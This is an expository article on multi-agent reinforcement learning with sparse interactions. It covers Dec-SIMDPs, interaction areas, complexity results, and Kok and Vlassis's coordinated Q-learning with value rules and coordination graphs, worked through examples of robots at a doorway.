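# Sparse interactions among learning agents: coordinating only in the states that require it

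## Background: why learning gets harder when agents share an environment

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and comes to favour the actions that have led to higher rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, so one agent's actions can change the rewards another receives. Often, the agents affect each other only occasionally. In *Sparse Cooperative Q-learning* (2004), Kok and Vlassis gave the example of two cleaning robots that have to avoid obstructing each other when they are in the same room but can ignore each other when they are in different rooms.

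Vehicles in an automated warehouse affect each other only at close range. Such agents have sparse interactions, meaning roughly that they affect one another in only a small part of all the situations they can be in. Algorithms for sparse interactions try to spend effort on coordination only in those situations.

### One agent

The usual model of a single agent's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ giving the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. For a cleaning robot on a grid, the state might be the cell it stands in and the actions might be one-cell moves in the four directions. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached its cell.

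A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The agent tries to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now contributes 8.1 to the sum.

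The Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. An agent that has the right Q-values needs nothing else: in each state it takes the action with the highest one. Since the agent usually does not know $T$ or $R$, it has to estimate these values from experience, and Q-learning is the standard way to do so. The agent keeps a table with one estimate for every pair of state and action. After each step it corrects one entry:

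$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the state the agent reached, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot's table holds 4 for "east" in its present cell. The robot moves east, receives a reward of $-1$, and arrives in a cell whose highest entry is 10. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the target value is $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$. This is 4 above the old estimate, so the robot raises the estimate by a tenth of the difference, to 4.4.

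Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that these estimates converge to the true Q-values with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink, but not too fast (their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite). The set-up also assumes that the average reward and the probability of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and the agent's own action, and that this dependence does not change over time.

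### Several agents

An MDP can therefore include a second agent only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour, as Littman (1994) noted in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. For agents that adapt, Littman proposed a wider model, the Markov game, which game theorists had known since the 1950s. A Markov game has $n$ agents and one set of states, but each agent $k$ has its own actions $A_k$ and its own reward function $R_k$. Transitions and rewards depend on the joint action $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, the combination of all the agents' choices. If all agents but one keep their policies fixed, the game becomes an MDP for the remaining agent.

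In the robot problems that follow, the state is a joint state, which combines the states of all the agents. The part that describes one agent, typically its position, is that agent's local state.

When rewards conflict, no single policy is best for every agent, so researchers settle for a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. The fully cooperative case, called a multiagent MDP (MMDP), is simpler because all agents receive the same reward. For a central planner, an MMDP is an ordinary MDP with a large set of joint actions. It differs from an ordinary MDP when the agents act, because each agent must choose its own part of the joint action.

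The models so far assume that every agent can observe the joint state. Real robots usually cannot, and two more models cover this case. In a decentralized partially observable MDP (Dec-POMDP), each agent receives only its own, possibly unreliable, observation and must choose its action from its history of observations and actions. A decentralized MDP (Dec-MDP) is the special case in which the agents' combined observations determine the joint state exactly. An example is two robots that each know their own position but not the other's.

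Planning for a team is much harder under partial observation than under full observation. Over a fixed number of steps, an MMDP is no harder in complexity terms than an MDP, and computers can solve both in polynomial time. A Dec-MDP is NEXP-complete even with two agents, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer could check in exponential time. In practice, solving a Dec-POMDP exactly may take double exponential time, according to *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014).

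The problem is easier, though, if the agents do not affect each other. *Decentralized MDPs with sparse interactions* (Melo and Veloso, 2011) collects the known results. If each agent's movements depend only on its own local state and action, the problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete. If the rewards separate as well, it splits into one MDP per agent, and each is easy to solve. If only the rewards separate, the problem stays NEXP-complete. Full independence is rare, but a problem in which the agents are independent in nearly every state seems like it should be nearly as easy.

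### Learning jointly

The most direct way to train a team is to treat it as one large agent. Each joint action counts as a single action, and ordinary Q-learning finds the optimal joint policy. Kok and Vlassis described two ways to do this. A central controller can learn the whole Q-table and send each robot its move. Alternatively, every robot can keep an identical copy of the table, as long as each one observes all actions and rewards and they all choose exploratory moves using the same random number generator and seed.

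A joint learner is any learner whose values depend on the joint state. In a milder version, each agent observes every agent's state but keeps values only for its own actions.

The obstacle is that the numbers of joint states and joint actions grow exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has $m$ local states, $n$ agents have $m^n$ joint states. Two robots on 43 cells have 1,849 joint states, while four robots on only 16 cells have 65,536. If each of the four robots can move in four directions, there are 256 joint actions in each joint state, so a table covering every combination needs almost 17 million entries. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions.

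Gathering enough experience is a bigger problem than memory. An entry is useless until the agents have tried it, preferably many times, and this takes a long time. Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, trained two predators and two prey for 200,000 episodes on grids of two sizes. The 5×5 grid had about 280,000 joint states, and the agents visited nearly all of them many times. The 8×8 grid had 11.3 million, and with the same training the agents reached only about half of them, most only once or twice.

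The number of joint actions does not always grow exponentially with the number of agents. In a counterexample from *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research*, agents divide up a fixed set of 1,000 control variables, so the number of joint actions is the same however many agents there are. With robots in a building, the numbers of joint states and joint actions do grow exponentially, because each extra robot adds a position and a set of moves.

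Joint learning can be impractical even with only two agents. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) uses one agent to quote prices and another to manage risk. The designers rejected a central learner because the product of the two action sets was already too large to handle, so they trained the agents separately despite the drawbacks.

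### Learning alone

An independent learner runs Q-learning on its own actions and rewards, ignoring the other agents. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) contrasts such agents with those that learn values for joint actions. If an independent learner uses only its local state, its Q-table stays the same size no matter how many agents join. However, its environment is no longer fixed, because the other agents are part of it and are also learning. This problem is called non-stationarity. An agent's expected reward can change even when its own policy doesn't, because the others have updated theirs (*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, 2025).

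A small game from Claus and Boutilier shows how badly learning can go when the other agent is learning too. Two agents with the same three actions choose simultaneously and repeatedly, and always receive the same reward. If both pick the first action, or both the third, they get 10. If both pick the second, they get 2. If one picks the first and the other the third, they get a penalty of, say, 100, and every other combination gives 0. Early on, both explore more or less at random. Against a random partner, the first action gives $(10 + 0 - 100)/3 = -30$ on average, and so does the third. The second gives $(0 + 2 + 0)/3$, or about 0.67. Each agent therefore drifts towards the second action, which makes it the best choice for the other, and they get stuck at a reward of 2 when they could get 10. The first action would have been worth 10 against a partner who had settled on it, so its value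 changes with the partner's behaviour even though the rules of the game stay the same.

The same example shows why the convergence proof no longer applies. Watkins and Dayan imagined writing each of the agent's experiences on a card and stacking the cards in a deck. Replaying the cards gives an artificial decision process, built so that its optimal values are exactly the agent's current Q-values. As the deck grows, the average rewards and transitions of this process approach those of the real environment, so the Q-values approach the real optimal values. If a second agent is also learning, the early cards record experiences with an unskilled partner and the later ones with a skilled partner, so there is no single real process for the deck to approach.

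Independent learning can still work without the guarantee. Kok and Vlassis warned that independent learners may oscillate, but they also pointed to several successful uses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the method "useful but dangerous", which seems fair. It notes strong results in some domains, especially with stabilising techniques such as sharing one set of parameters among all agents.

Information about joint actions does not solve the problem by itself. In Claus and Boutilier's game, the agents that learned joint values failed in the same way. They had learned that the first action gave a reward of 10 when the partner chose the right action, but they chose by averaging over the partner's past actions, and that average is close to the value an independent learner estimates. A team that directly picks the best joint action, as Kok and Vlassis's large single agent does, avoids this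 failure once it has tried the combinations often enough.

### Between the two

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, compares the two extremes in gridworld experiments where two robots must reach their goals without colliding. The table sizes below follow from the numbers of states and actions.

| Maze | Learner | States | Table entries | Collisions | Steps to goal |
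|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 cells (minimum 3 steps) | Independent | 9 | 36 | 2.7 | 22.2 |
| | Joint state, own action | 81 | 324 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| | Joint state, joint action | 81 | 1,296 | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 43 cells (minimum 4 steps) | Independent | 43 | 172 | 0.4 | 9.3 |
| | Joint state, own action | 1,849 | 7,396 | 0.1 | 5.7 |
| | Joint state, joint action | 1,849 | 29,584 | 0.0 | 7.6 |

In the small maze, each robot's sensible first move leads straight into the other robot, and independent learners do badly. In the larger maze, they still take more steps, but the gap is much narrower. The learner with the biggest table collides least there, but it needs more steps than the learner that chooses only its own action. *Adaptive State Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (De Hauwere, Vrancx and Nowé, 2011) extended the comparison to a maze that gave the joint learners 3,025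 states. After 2,000 episodes, the joint learners still had no good policy. The independent learners did comparatively well, partly by luck, because random exploratory moves on the long way to a tunnel entrance could keep them from arriving together.

Atif and Atif's predator-prey experiments support the same conclusion. All their agents observed the joint state, so the experiments tested the value of learning joint actions. On both grids, central learners, which learned values for joint actions, did worse than agents that learned values only for their own actions, and the central-learning predators did not coordinate more. Acting on the best joint action did cut capture time by 42% in one setting, on the small grid with fast prey and unlimited stamina. It did not help in any setting on the large grid, because the agents had mostly never tried the best joint action. A single predator could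 catch prey in this task, so the results are weak evidence about problems that require teamwork. They do suggest that joint learning is not worthwhile in places where agents can manage alone.

Kok and Vlassis therefore proposed a middle course for their cleaning robots, which learn joint values in the states where they need to coordinate and learn alone in all the others. In a building with ten rooms of ten cells each, a full joint table for two robots with four moves each has 10,000 joint states and 160,000 entries. If the robots need to coordinate only when they share a room, the joint table shrinks to 1,000 states and 16,000 entries. The two individual tables add 800 entries, bringing the total to about a tenth of the original. Each robot can also gather experience for its individual table wherever the other one is.

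Kok and Vlassis assumed that the designer knows beforehand which states require coordination. Nowé, Vrancx and De Hauwere (2012), in *Game Theory and Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, described a more ambitious two-layer arrangement in which the upper layer learns when to take another agent into account, and the lower layer applies a single-agent or multi-agent method based on the result. Both approaches depend on identifying the right set of states. The savings disappear if the set is too large. If it omits a state where the robots can collide, they act as independent learners in that state.

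## What it means for agents to interact only in some states

To choose the states in which robots must coordinate, a designer needs a test for whether they affect each other in a given state. Melo and Veloso gave an exact test for teams that share a single reward, and explained it using the example of two robots and a doorway.

A narrow doorway, D, joins two rooms of ten cells each. Each robot can stand in any of 21 cells, so the pair has 21 × 21 = 441 joint states. Robot 1 is heading for cell 20 and Robot 2 for cell 9, in the other room. A robot that tries to move to a neighbouring cell succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays put. The team receives a reward of 1 for each robot at its goal. If both robots are in the doorway at once, they collide. The team then loses 20, and each robot's next move fails with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2.

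### Splitting the reward and the transitions

Melo and Veloso write the team's reward as one term per agent plus a number of interaction terms:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k(s_k,a_k) + \sum_{i=1}^{M} R^I_i(s_{K_i},a_{K_i})$$

The individual term $R_k$ depends only on agent $k$'s own local state and action. (A local state may include features that all agents share but none can change, such as the time of day.) Each interaction term $R^I_i$ depends on the local states and actions of one particular group of agents, $K_i$. The two robots need only one such term:

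$$R(s,a) = [s_1 = 20] + [s_2 = 9] - 20\,[s_1 = s_2 = D]$$

A square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if not. (The article's own version of this split leaves out the factor of −20, evidently by mistake, since its reward function includes the penalty.)

The transition probabilities split in a similar way. In an ordinary joint state, the probability of reaching the next joint state is a product with one factor per agent, and each factor depends only on that agent's own local state and action. If Robot 1 in cell 3 and Robot 2 in cell 12 both try to move, the probability that both succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. In exceptional joint states, a joint probability for the whole group replaces the product. The only exception here is (D,D), where Robot 1's chance of moving on drops to 0.6 because Robot 2 is in the way.

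Any problem can be written in this form by putting all the agents in one group, setting the individual terms to zero and treating the entire reward as an interaction term. The same works for the transitions. The form therefore places no restriction on the problem, and the interactions are sparse only if some choice of terms makes the interaction terms zero in almost all joint states. In the doorway problem, they are zero in 440 of the 441 joint states.

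Two agents are independent in a joint state if the reward and the transitions in that state can each be split among groups of agents so that no group contains both. One such split is enough. Another split might put Robot 1's goal reward in the interaction term, but that would not make the robots dependent. If no split works, at least one agent depends on the other.

Dependence can be one-way, as when a loaded truck slows the bicycle behind it but the bicycle has no effect on the truck. Melo and Veloso note this, but their formal definition is symmetric if taken literally, because it refers to a group of agents without regard to order. The sensible reading is that one agent depends on another in a state if the other's local state or action changes the first agent's reward or next local state.

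An interaction state is a joint state in which a group of agents depend on one another, directly or through other members. The group is the smallest one that includes every agent a member depends on and every agent that depends on a member. If robots A and B obstruct each other in a corridor, and B and C do too, then all three interact, even if A and C don't obstruct each other. The doorway problem has a single interaction state, (D,D).

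### From one state to an area

The robots have already collided once they are in (D,D), so they have to avoid the collision a step earlier, for example in (6,15), where they stand on opposite sides of the doorway. They are independent there by definition, because neither affects the other's reward and their moves succeed or fail separately. Yet if both try to enter the doorway, they collide with probability 0.64, for an expected loss of 12.8. If one waits, the other can enter safely. Robot 1's best move therefore depends on whether Robot 2 is waiting on the other side, which it needs to know before it enters.

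Melo and Veloso therefore define an interaction area, a set of joint states with four properties:

- It consists of joint states of some group of agents, and leaves out everyone else.
- It contains at least one interaction state for that group.
- Whenever the group leaves the area, the transition probability is a product of individual ones.
- It is connected, meaning that for any two states in it, the agents can get from one to the other, in at least one direction, without leaving the area.

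For the doorway, the chosen area consists of the 3 × 3 = 9 joint states in which each robot is in cell 6, in cell 15 or in the doorway, about 2% of the total. The third property rules out an area consisting of (D,D) alone, because a robot's chance of leaving the doorway depends on whether the other robot is there. One step after (D,D), each robot can be in cell 6, cell 15 or the doorway, so including every joint state reachable in that step gives exactly these nine.

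The argument works only because a collision disturbs the robots' movements as well as their reward. If a penalty were the only effect of a collision, (D,D) alone would have all four properties, and the robots would learn each other's positions only after colliding. The definition determines which areas are admissible, but the designer must choose a useful one. Larger areas would also be admissible here, and in Melo and Veloso's experiments the choice greatly affected whether robots could avoid penalties without losing time.

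### The Dec-SIMDP

Agents can choose actions together only if they know where the others are. A problem has observable interactions if, inside every interaction area, each agent's observation reveals the local states of all the agents involved. The robots might see each other with cameras or exchange positions by radio. Outside these areas, each agent may know only its own local state.

A problem has sparse interactions if the agents are independent everywhere outside a list of interaction areas, and each area is much smaller than the set of all joint states of its group. There is no threshold for "much smaller". A Dec-MDP with interactions that are both sparse and observable is a decentralized sparse-interaction Markov decision process, or Dec-SIMDP. It has two kinds of component:

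- one ordinary MDP per agent, which describes the agent's task as if it were alone;
- one multiagent MDP per interaction area, in which the agents involved see each other and decide jointly.

In the doorway problem, each individual MDP has 21 states. The joint model formally covers all 441 joint states, with only the interaction term as its reward, but the robots need it in just nine of them. Restricting the joint model to a group of agents saves more states when there are more agents. If a third robot moved around the same 21 cells without ever affecting the other two, the three robots would have 9,261 joint states, but the joint model for the doorway would still have 441.

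If there are no interaction areas, a Dec-SIMDP is a set of separate MDPs. If one area covers every joint state, the Dec-SIMDP is a multiagent MDP in which every agent always observes the full joint state. Most practical problems fall between these two cases.

Independence in a state concerns only the current reward and the next transition. A robot ten cells from the doorway may still do better on a different route if another robot is likely to reach the doorway at the same time. Planning for the first robot as if it were alone until it enters the interaction area is therefore an approximation. Planning algorithms for the Dec-SIMDP differ in whether they account for such meetings in advance.

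### Ideas that resemble sparse interactions

In reinforcement learning, "sparse" more often describes rewards than interactions. A robot that receives no reward until it finds the exit of a maze has sparse rewards, even if it is alone. Robots that are penalized for using fuel at every step have frequent rewards but may hardly ever interact. In the doorway problem, the reward differs from zero in 42 joint states, but the robots are independent in the 41 where one or both are at their goals.

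Sparsity can also describe which agents affect which others. Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Locality of Interaction in Factored Dec-POMDPs*, used an example with three firefighters and a row of four houses. Each firefighter can work only at one of two adjacent houses, so the first and third never work at the same house. This network of who works with whom has few links, but they are permanent, because neighbouring firefighters share responsibility for the house between them in every state. Two agents either have a link or do not, so their network has no sparsity to exploit, but two robots with a doorway between them can still ignore each other nearly all the time.

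Even when agents have few direct links, the effects of their actions spread over time. At the last step, the expected reward for the first house depends only on the first firefighter's action. One step earlier, it also depends on the second firefighter's action, because fire spreads between houses. Two steps before the last, it depends on the actions of all three. Oliehoek and colleagues still obtained a hundredfold speed-up in a preliminary experiment by exploiting the independence at the last step, where most of the computation takes place.

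Transition independence is a stricter condition on movement. In *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues (2004) studied teams in which no agent's actions can change another's local state or observations. Their example is a pair of Mars rovers that explore adjacent areas and cannot communicate. If both run the same experiment at a site on the border, the second result adds little, so the team's reward is less than the sum of the rewards for each experiment alone. The rovers affect each other only through this reward, though they may run the experiments hours apart and never meet.

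The doorway robots are not transition independent, since each can obstruct the other. Melo and Veloso called their model "at the same time, more general and more specific" than a transition-independent one. It lets agents disturb each other's movements, but only within small areas where they can see each other.

Whether transitions are independent can depend on the resolution of the model. Becker and colleagues also described reconnaissance drones on a grid whose squares are a mile wide, so many drones can occupy a square without interfering. If the grid were fine enough to represent collisions, the drones would interact in a few joint states.

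A shared resource can couple agents who are far apart. *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, by Allen and Zilberstein, gives the example of two people who act independently except that they share the only rowboat for crossing a stream. Once one of them has rowed across, the other no longer can. Melo and Veloso count some resource problems as sparse, provided that the agents interact only when they need the resource. The rowboat is an awkward case because its absence matters whenever the second person wants to cross, wherever the first has gone since. The interaction therefore covers many joint states in which the two are nowhere near each other, and the Dec-SIMDP would require the second person to know the first one's location in all of them. If the resource were a battery that both agents drained with every action, the interaction would not be sparse at all.

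### Rare interactions and weak ones

How often agents interact is separate from how much interaction reduces their performance. Melo and Veloso measured this effect by letting robots plan their routes as if they were alone. The table compares the results on five of their ten test maps with those of the best joint policy, under which every robot sees all the others. Map 1 has the same dimensions as the doorway problem. Map 4 has four robots, and the other maps have two.

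| Map | Joint states | Share in interaction areas | Collisions per trial, robots planning alone | Reward, robots planning alone | Reward, best joint policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 441 | 2.0% | 0.409 | 5.9 | 12.1 |
| Map 4 | 65,536 | 1.8% | 1.943 | −4.7 | 16.4 |
| SUNY | 5,476 | 5.2% | 0.000 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| MIT | 2,401 | 8.0% | 0.010 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| ISR | 1,849 | 11.0% | 0.004 | 14.3 | 14.4 |

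On Map 1, interaction areas make up 2% of the joint states, and the robots lose half their reward if they ignore them. On the ISR map, the share is five times as large, but the robots lose almost no reward by ignoring these areas. The share of joint states in interaction areas is therefore a poor guide to the value of coordination, because it doesn't account for the size of the penalty or how often the robots' routes bring them into an area together. On some maps, the starting positions and goals keep the robots out of each other's way without any coordination.

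The opposite case is interference that is constant but hardly matters. Suppose that two robots' radios disturb each other slightly, reducing the team's reward by up to 0.001 per step, depending on the distance between them. Practically every joint state is then an interaction state, because the definition counts even small effects. But with the discount factor of 0.95 from Melo and Veloso's experiments, ignoring the interference forever reduces the total discounted reward by at most 0.001/(1 − 0.95) = 0.02. The definition therefore excludes the radio noise from sparse interactions because it occurs almost everywhere, even though it is much safer to ignore than a collision in one doorway, which does count as sparse.

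Witwicki and Durfee (2010), in *Influence-Based Policy Abstraction for Weakly-Coupled Dec-POMDPs*, tried to measure influence directly among agents whose choices mostly don't affect one another. In one example, a satellite can plan a path for a rover, which cuts the rover's trip from six hours to three with probability 0.9. The rover needs only the probability and timing of getting a path, not the satellite's full policy, which also covers tasks such as weather forecasting.

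An agent sometimes needs only a single number to account for another agent's policy. In another of their examples, one rover must prepare a site before a second rover visits it, and the preparation can finish only at hour 4. The only thing the second rover needs to know about the first rover's policy is the probability that the site is ready at hour 4. If the preparation could finish at any hour, the second rover would need one probability for each hour.

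Influence that is weak in this sense can still have a large effect. The second rover's visit succeeds if and only if the site is ready. The influence is weak because many different policies of the first rover have the same effect on the second.

Witwicki and Durfee (2011), in *Towards a Unifying Characterization for Quantifying Weak Coupling in Dec-POMDPs*, turned this into one of three measures of coupling:

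- the number of agents whose policies affect a given agent's reward;
- the amount of the world's state that an agent must keep track of to respond well to the others;
- the degree of influence, which is the number of meaningfully different policies an agent has, divided by the number of all its policies.

Two policies count as the same if they lead the other agents to the same best responses. If a satellite had 1,000 policies but the rover had only ten different best responses to them, the degree of influence would be 0.01.

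The measures combine to affect how hard a problem is, so counting interacting agents or interaction states captures only part of the difficulty. In tests with teams of four, Witwicki and Durfee varied how much freedom the agents had in timing their tasks. With little freedom, there were few distinct ways to influence a teammate, and computing time was about the same whether three agents influenced one or one influenced three. As the freedom grew, the gap in computing time widened exponentially.

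Allen and Zilberstein (2007), in *Agent Influence as a Predictor of Difficulty for Decentralized Problem-Solving*, proposed the influence gap, which compares how strongly each of two agents can affect the state and the joint reward. When the gap is large, one agent has much more control than the other, and the problem is typically easier to solve. But the gap is a single number for the whole problem, so it does not identify the states where one robot must account for another. Melo and Veloso suggested relating the gap to the size and number of interaction areas, but left this for future work.

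More recently, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, measured how much one trained agent's action reveals about another's at the same moment, beyond what their current observations already explain. They applied this and related measures to 37 benchmark scenarios and found that coordination was common but took very different forms. The first measure is badly suited to finding a doorway because it averages over everything the agents do, so a rare encounter barely changes it. If both robots see each other and follow a fixed right-of-way rule, the measure is exactly zero, because their observations already determine their actions.

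### How hard the problem is in the worst case

In the worst case, a problem with nearly independent agents can be much harder than one with fully independent agents. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) identifies classes of team problems whose difficulty ranges from NEXP to polynomial time. Allen and Zilberstein later showed that even small departures from independence can bring back the full difficulty. The table compares their results with the classes already mentioned, for problems with a fixed number of steps.

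| How the agents affect each other | Worst case |
|---|---|
| In any way (general Dec-MDP) | NEXP-complete |
| Through what they can do or observe, with separate rewards | NEXP-complete |
| One agent's completed task changes the outcome of another's action | NEXP-complete |
| The same, but with very few such dependencies | In NP |
| One agent's choices limit the actions available to another | NEXP-complete |
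| Only through a joint reward (transitions and observations independent) | NP-complete |
| Not at all | Polynomial time |

Planning is easier when agents interact only through a joint reward, because each agent's current local state contains everything useful in its history. Its policy can then be a table with one action for each local state and step, which is small enough to write down and check in polynomial time. In a general Dec-MDP, an agent may need to remember its whole sequence of observations, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps.

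The hardness proofs use a puzzle in which the task is to cover a square board with tiles so that all neighbouring tiles match. The board is exponentially larger than its description. In the team version, each of two agents receives one location on the board and must name a tile for it without knowing the other's location. They can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the entire board, so finding a good joint policy is as hard as solving the puzzle.

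Allen and Zilberstein adapted this proof to agents with separate rewards by letting one agent's actions affect the other's local state. Their construction needs a number of dependencies proportional to the number of states. If the number of dependencies grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so that doubling the states adds at most a fixed number of dependencies, the problem is in NP. The rowboat example belongs to the class of problems in which one agent's choices limit another's actions, and this class is NEXP-complete.

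These results concern the hardest problems in each class, and a typical problem may be much easier. Much of the general problem's difficulty comes from reasoning over a long history, but Tessera and colleagues found that only 43% of their scenarios required agents to have memory to do well.

Nobody in this line of work has proved the worst-case complexity of Dec-SIMDPs. Melo and Veloso "expect" it to lie between that of transition-independent Dec-MDPs and that of general Dec-MDPs. The upper bound holds because every Dec-SIMDP is a Dec-MDP. The lower bound is less clear because a transition-independent Dec-MDP may couple rewards in states where the agents cannot see each other, which a Dec-SIMDP does not allow. Allen and Zilberstein's hardness proofs do not apply directly, because they rely on agents being unable to see each other's local states when they interact.

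The problem can be solved in polynomial time both when there are no interaction areas and when one area covers everything, so the difficulty does not simply increase with the size of the areas. Any extra difficulty must come from the cases in between, where agents that will meet again have to act for a while without seeing each other.

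## Learning when the coordination states are known in advance

When a designer has already listed the joint states in which robots must coordinate, the robots still have to learn what to do in those states and how valuable it is to reach or avoid them. Kok and Vlassis proposed two algorithms for this. The simpler one combines two kinds of Q-table, and the more general one lets the group of coordinating agents vary from state to state. In both, each agent receives its own reward, and the team tries to maximize the sum of these rewards.

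### Individual tables and a shared table

Kok and Vlassis call the listed states coordinated and the rest uncoordinated. In the simple version, each agent $i$ keeps an individual table $Q_i(s,a_i)$ for uncoordinated states, and the agents share one table $Q(s,a)$ for coordinated states. In a coordinated state, they take the joint action with the highest value in the shared table. In an uncoordinated state, each agent chooses from its own table, and the algorithm treats the team's value as the sum of the individual values.

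Between two coordinated states, the agents update the shared table as joint learners, and between two uncoordinated states they update their own tables as independent learners. The two crossings need rules of their own, because the state the agents have just reached is in the other kind of table. After a step from a coordinated state $s$ to an uncoordinated state $s'$, the agents add up their individual values:

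$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ R_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'_i} Q_i(s',a'_i) \right]$$

After a step in the other direction, from an uncoordinated state $s$ to a coordinated state $s'$, each agent takes an equal share of the joint value:

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a_i) + \alpha \left[ R_i(s,a_i) + \gamma\, \frac{1}{n} \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \right]$$

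For example, two cleaning robots are in different rooms, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. Robot 1 moves into Robot 2's room. Robot 1's entry for this move is 5, Robot 2's entry for its action is 3, and each receives a reward of $-1$. In the room they now share, the best joint action has a value of 12, so each robot's share is 6. Both have a target of $-1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 4.4$. Robot 1's entry falls from 5 to 4.94, and Robot 2's rises from 3 to 3.14.

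The sum of the two entries has risen from 8 to 8.08. A joint learner with an entry of 8 would have made the same change, since its target would have been $-2 + 0.9 \times 12 = 8.8$. If each robot had used the full 12 in its own target, the sum would have counted the same future reward twice.

Any shares that add up to 1 would prevent double counting. Equal shares treat every agent as contributing equally to the coordination, which can mislead an agent that takes most of the penalty. Suppose Robot 1 must take a penalty of 4 to reach a room where the pair can then earn a reward of 6. The team gains $-4 + 0.9 \times 6 = 1.4$. Robot 1 is credited with only half of the later reward, so its own total is $-4 + 0.9 \times 3 = -1.3$ and it stays away. Kok and Vlassis left the consequences of equal shares for future work.

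A more obvious drawback is that every agent has to coordinate in a coordinated state, even if only two are in each other's way. With ten robots and four moves each, the shared table needs 1,048,576 entries for one encounter between two robots at a doorway, although the other eight robots' moves don't affect it.

### Value rules and coordination graphs

Kok and Vlassis let only some of the agents coordinate by adopting a representation from *Context-Specific Multiagent Coordination and Planning with Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Venkataraman and Koller, 2002). The representation breaks the team's value into value rules. Each rule pairs a context with a number that is added to the team's total whenever the context holds. The context can specify features of the state, the actions of some agents, or both. In an example from Guestrin and colleagues, two agents face each other in a narrow hallway,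 and a rule subtracts 1,000 from the total if both go straight ahead.

Several rules can apply at once, and their values add up. With $k$ rules, there can be as many as $2^k$ different totals, so a short list of rules can describe a complicated value function. The list is also easy to extend. If the floor of a room turns out to be too weak for two agents, the designer adds one rule with a negative value for the case where both go in.

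The rules determine a coordination graph. Each agent is a node, and an edge joins two agents if some rule depends on both their actions. Before choosing their actions, the agents discard every rule whose context does not match the current state. When the two agents are not in the hallway, they discard the hallway rule, and the edge between them is removed unless another rule connects them. The graph can therefore change at every step, and each agent needs to observe only the state features that appear in its own rules.

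### Finding the best joint action

Once the agents have discarded the irrelevant rules, they need to find the joint action with the highest total. Variable elimination usually does this with far less work than comparing all joint actions. Agents drop out of the graph one at a time. Before dropping out, each agent computes its best action for every combination of its neighbours' actions and passes on the resulting values.

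Kok and Vlassis illustrated this with four agents that each have two possible actions, here called "go" and "wait". In the current state, four rules apply:

| Context | Value |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 goes and Agent 3 waits | 4 |
| Agent 1 goes and Agent 2 waits | 5 |
| Agent 2 waits | 2 |
| Agents 2 and 3 both go | 5 |

A fifth rule, worth 10, connects Agents 3 and 4, but it does not apply in this state. That leaves Agent 4 with no rules, so it can take either action.

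Agent 3 drops out first. It collects the two rules that depend on its action and finds its best reply to each combination of the other two agents' actions:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3's best reply | Value of the two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes | Goes | Go | 5 |
| Goes | Waits | Wait | 4 |
| Waits | Goes | Go | 5 |
| Waits | Waits | Either | 0 |

Agent 3 passes these values to Agent 2, which adds them to the remaining rules. If Agent 1 goes, the total is 5 if Agent 2 also goes and 4 + 5 + 2 = 11 if it waits, so Agent 2 would wait. If Agent 1 waits, the total is 5 if Agent 2 goes and 2 if it also waits, so Agent 2 would go. Agent 2 passes the two best totals, 11 and 5, to Agent 1 and drops out. Agent 1 then chooses to go, for a total of 11.

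The agents now fix their actions in reverse order. Since Agent 1 goes, Agent 2 waits, and so Agent 3 waits too. If Agents 2 and 3 had looked only at the rule they share, both would have gone, and the team would have received 5.

The order in which agents are eliminated does not affect the total. *Coordination Graphs*, a course handout that works through the same rules, also eliminates Agent 1 first. Agent 1's best action is to go, whatever the others do, and the total is again 11.

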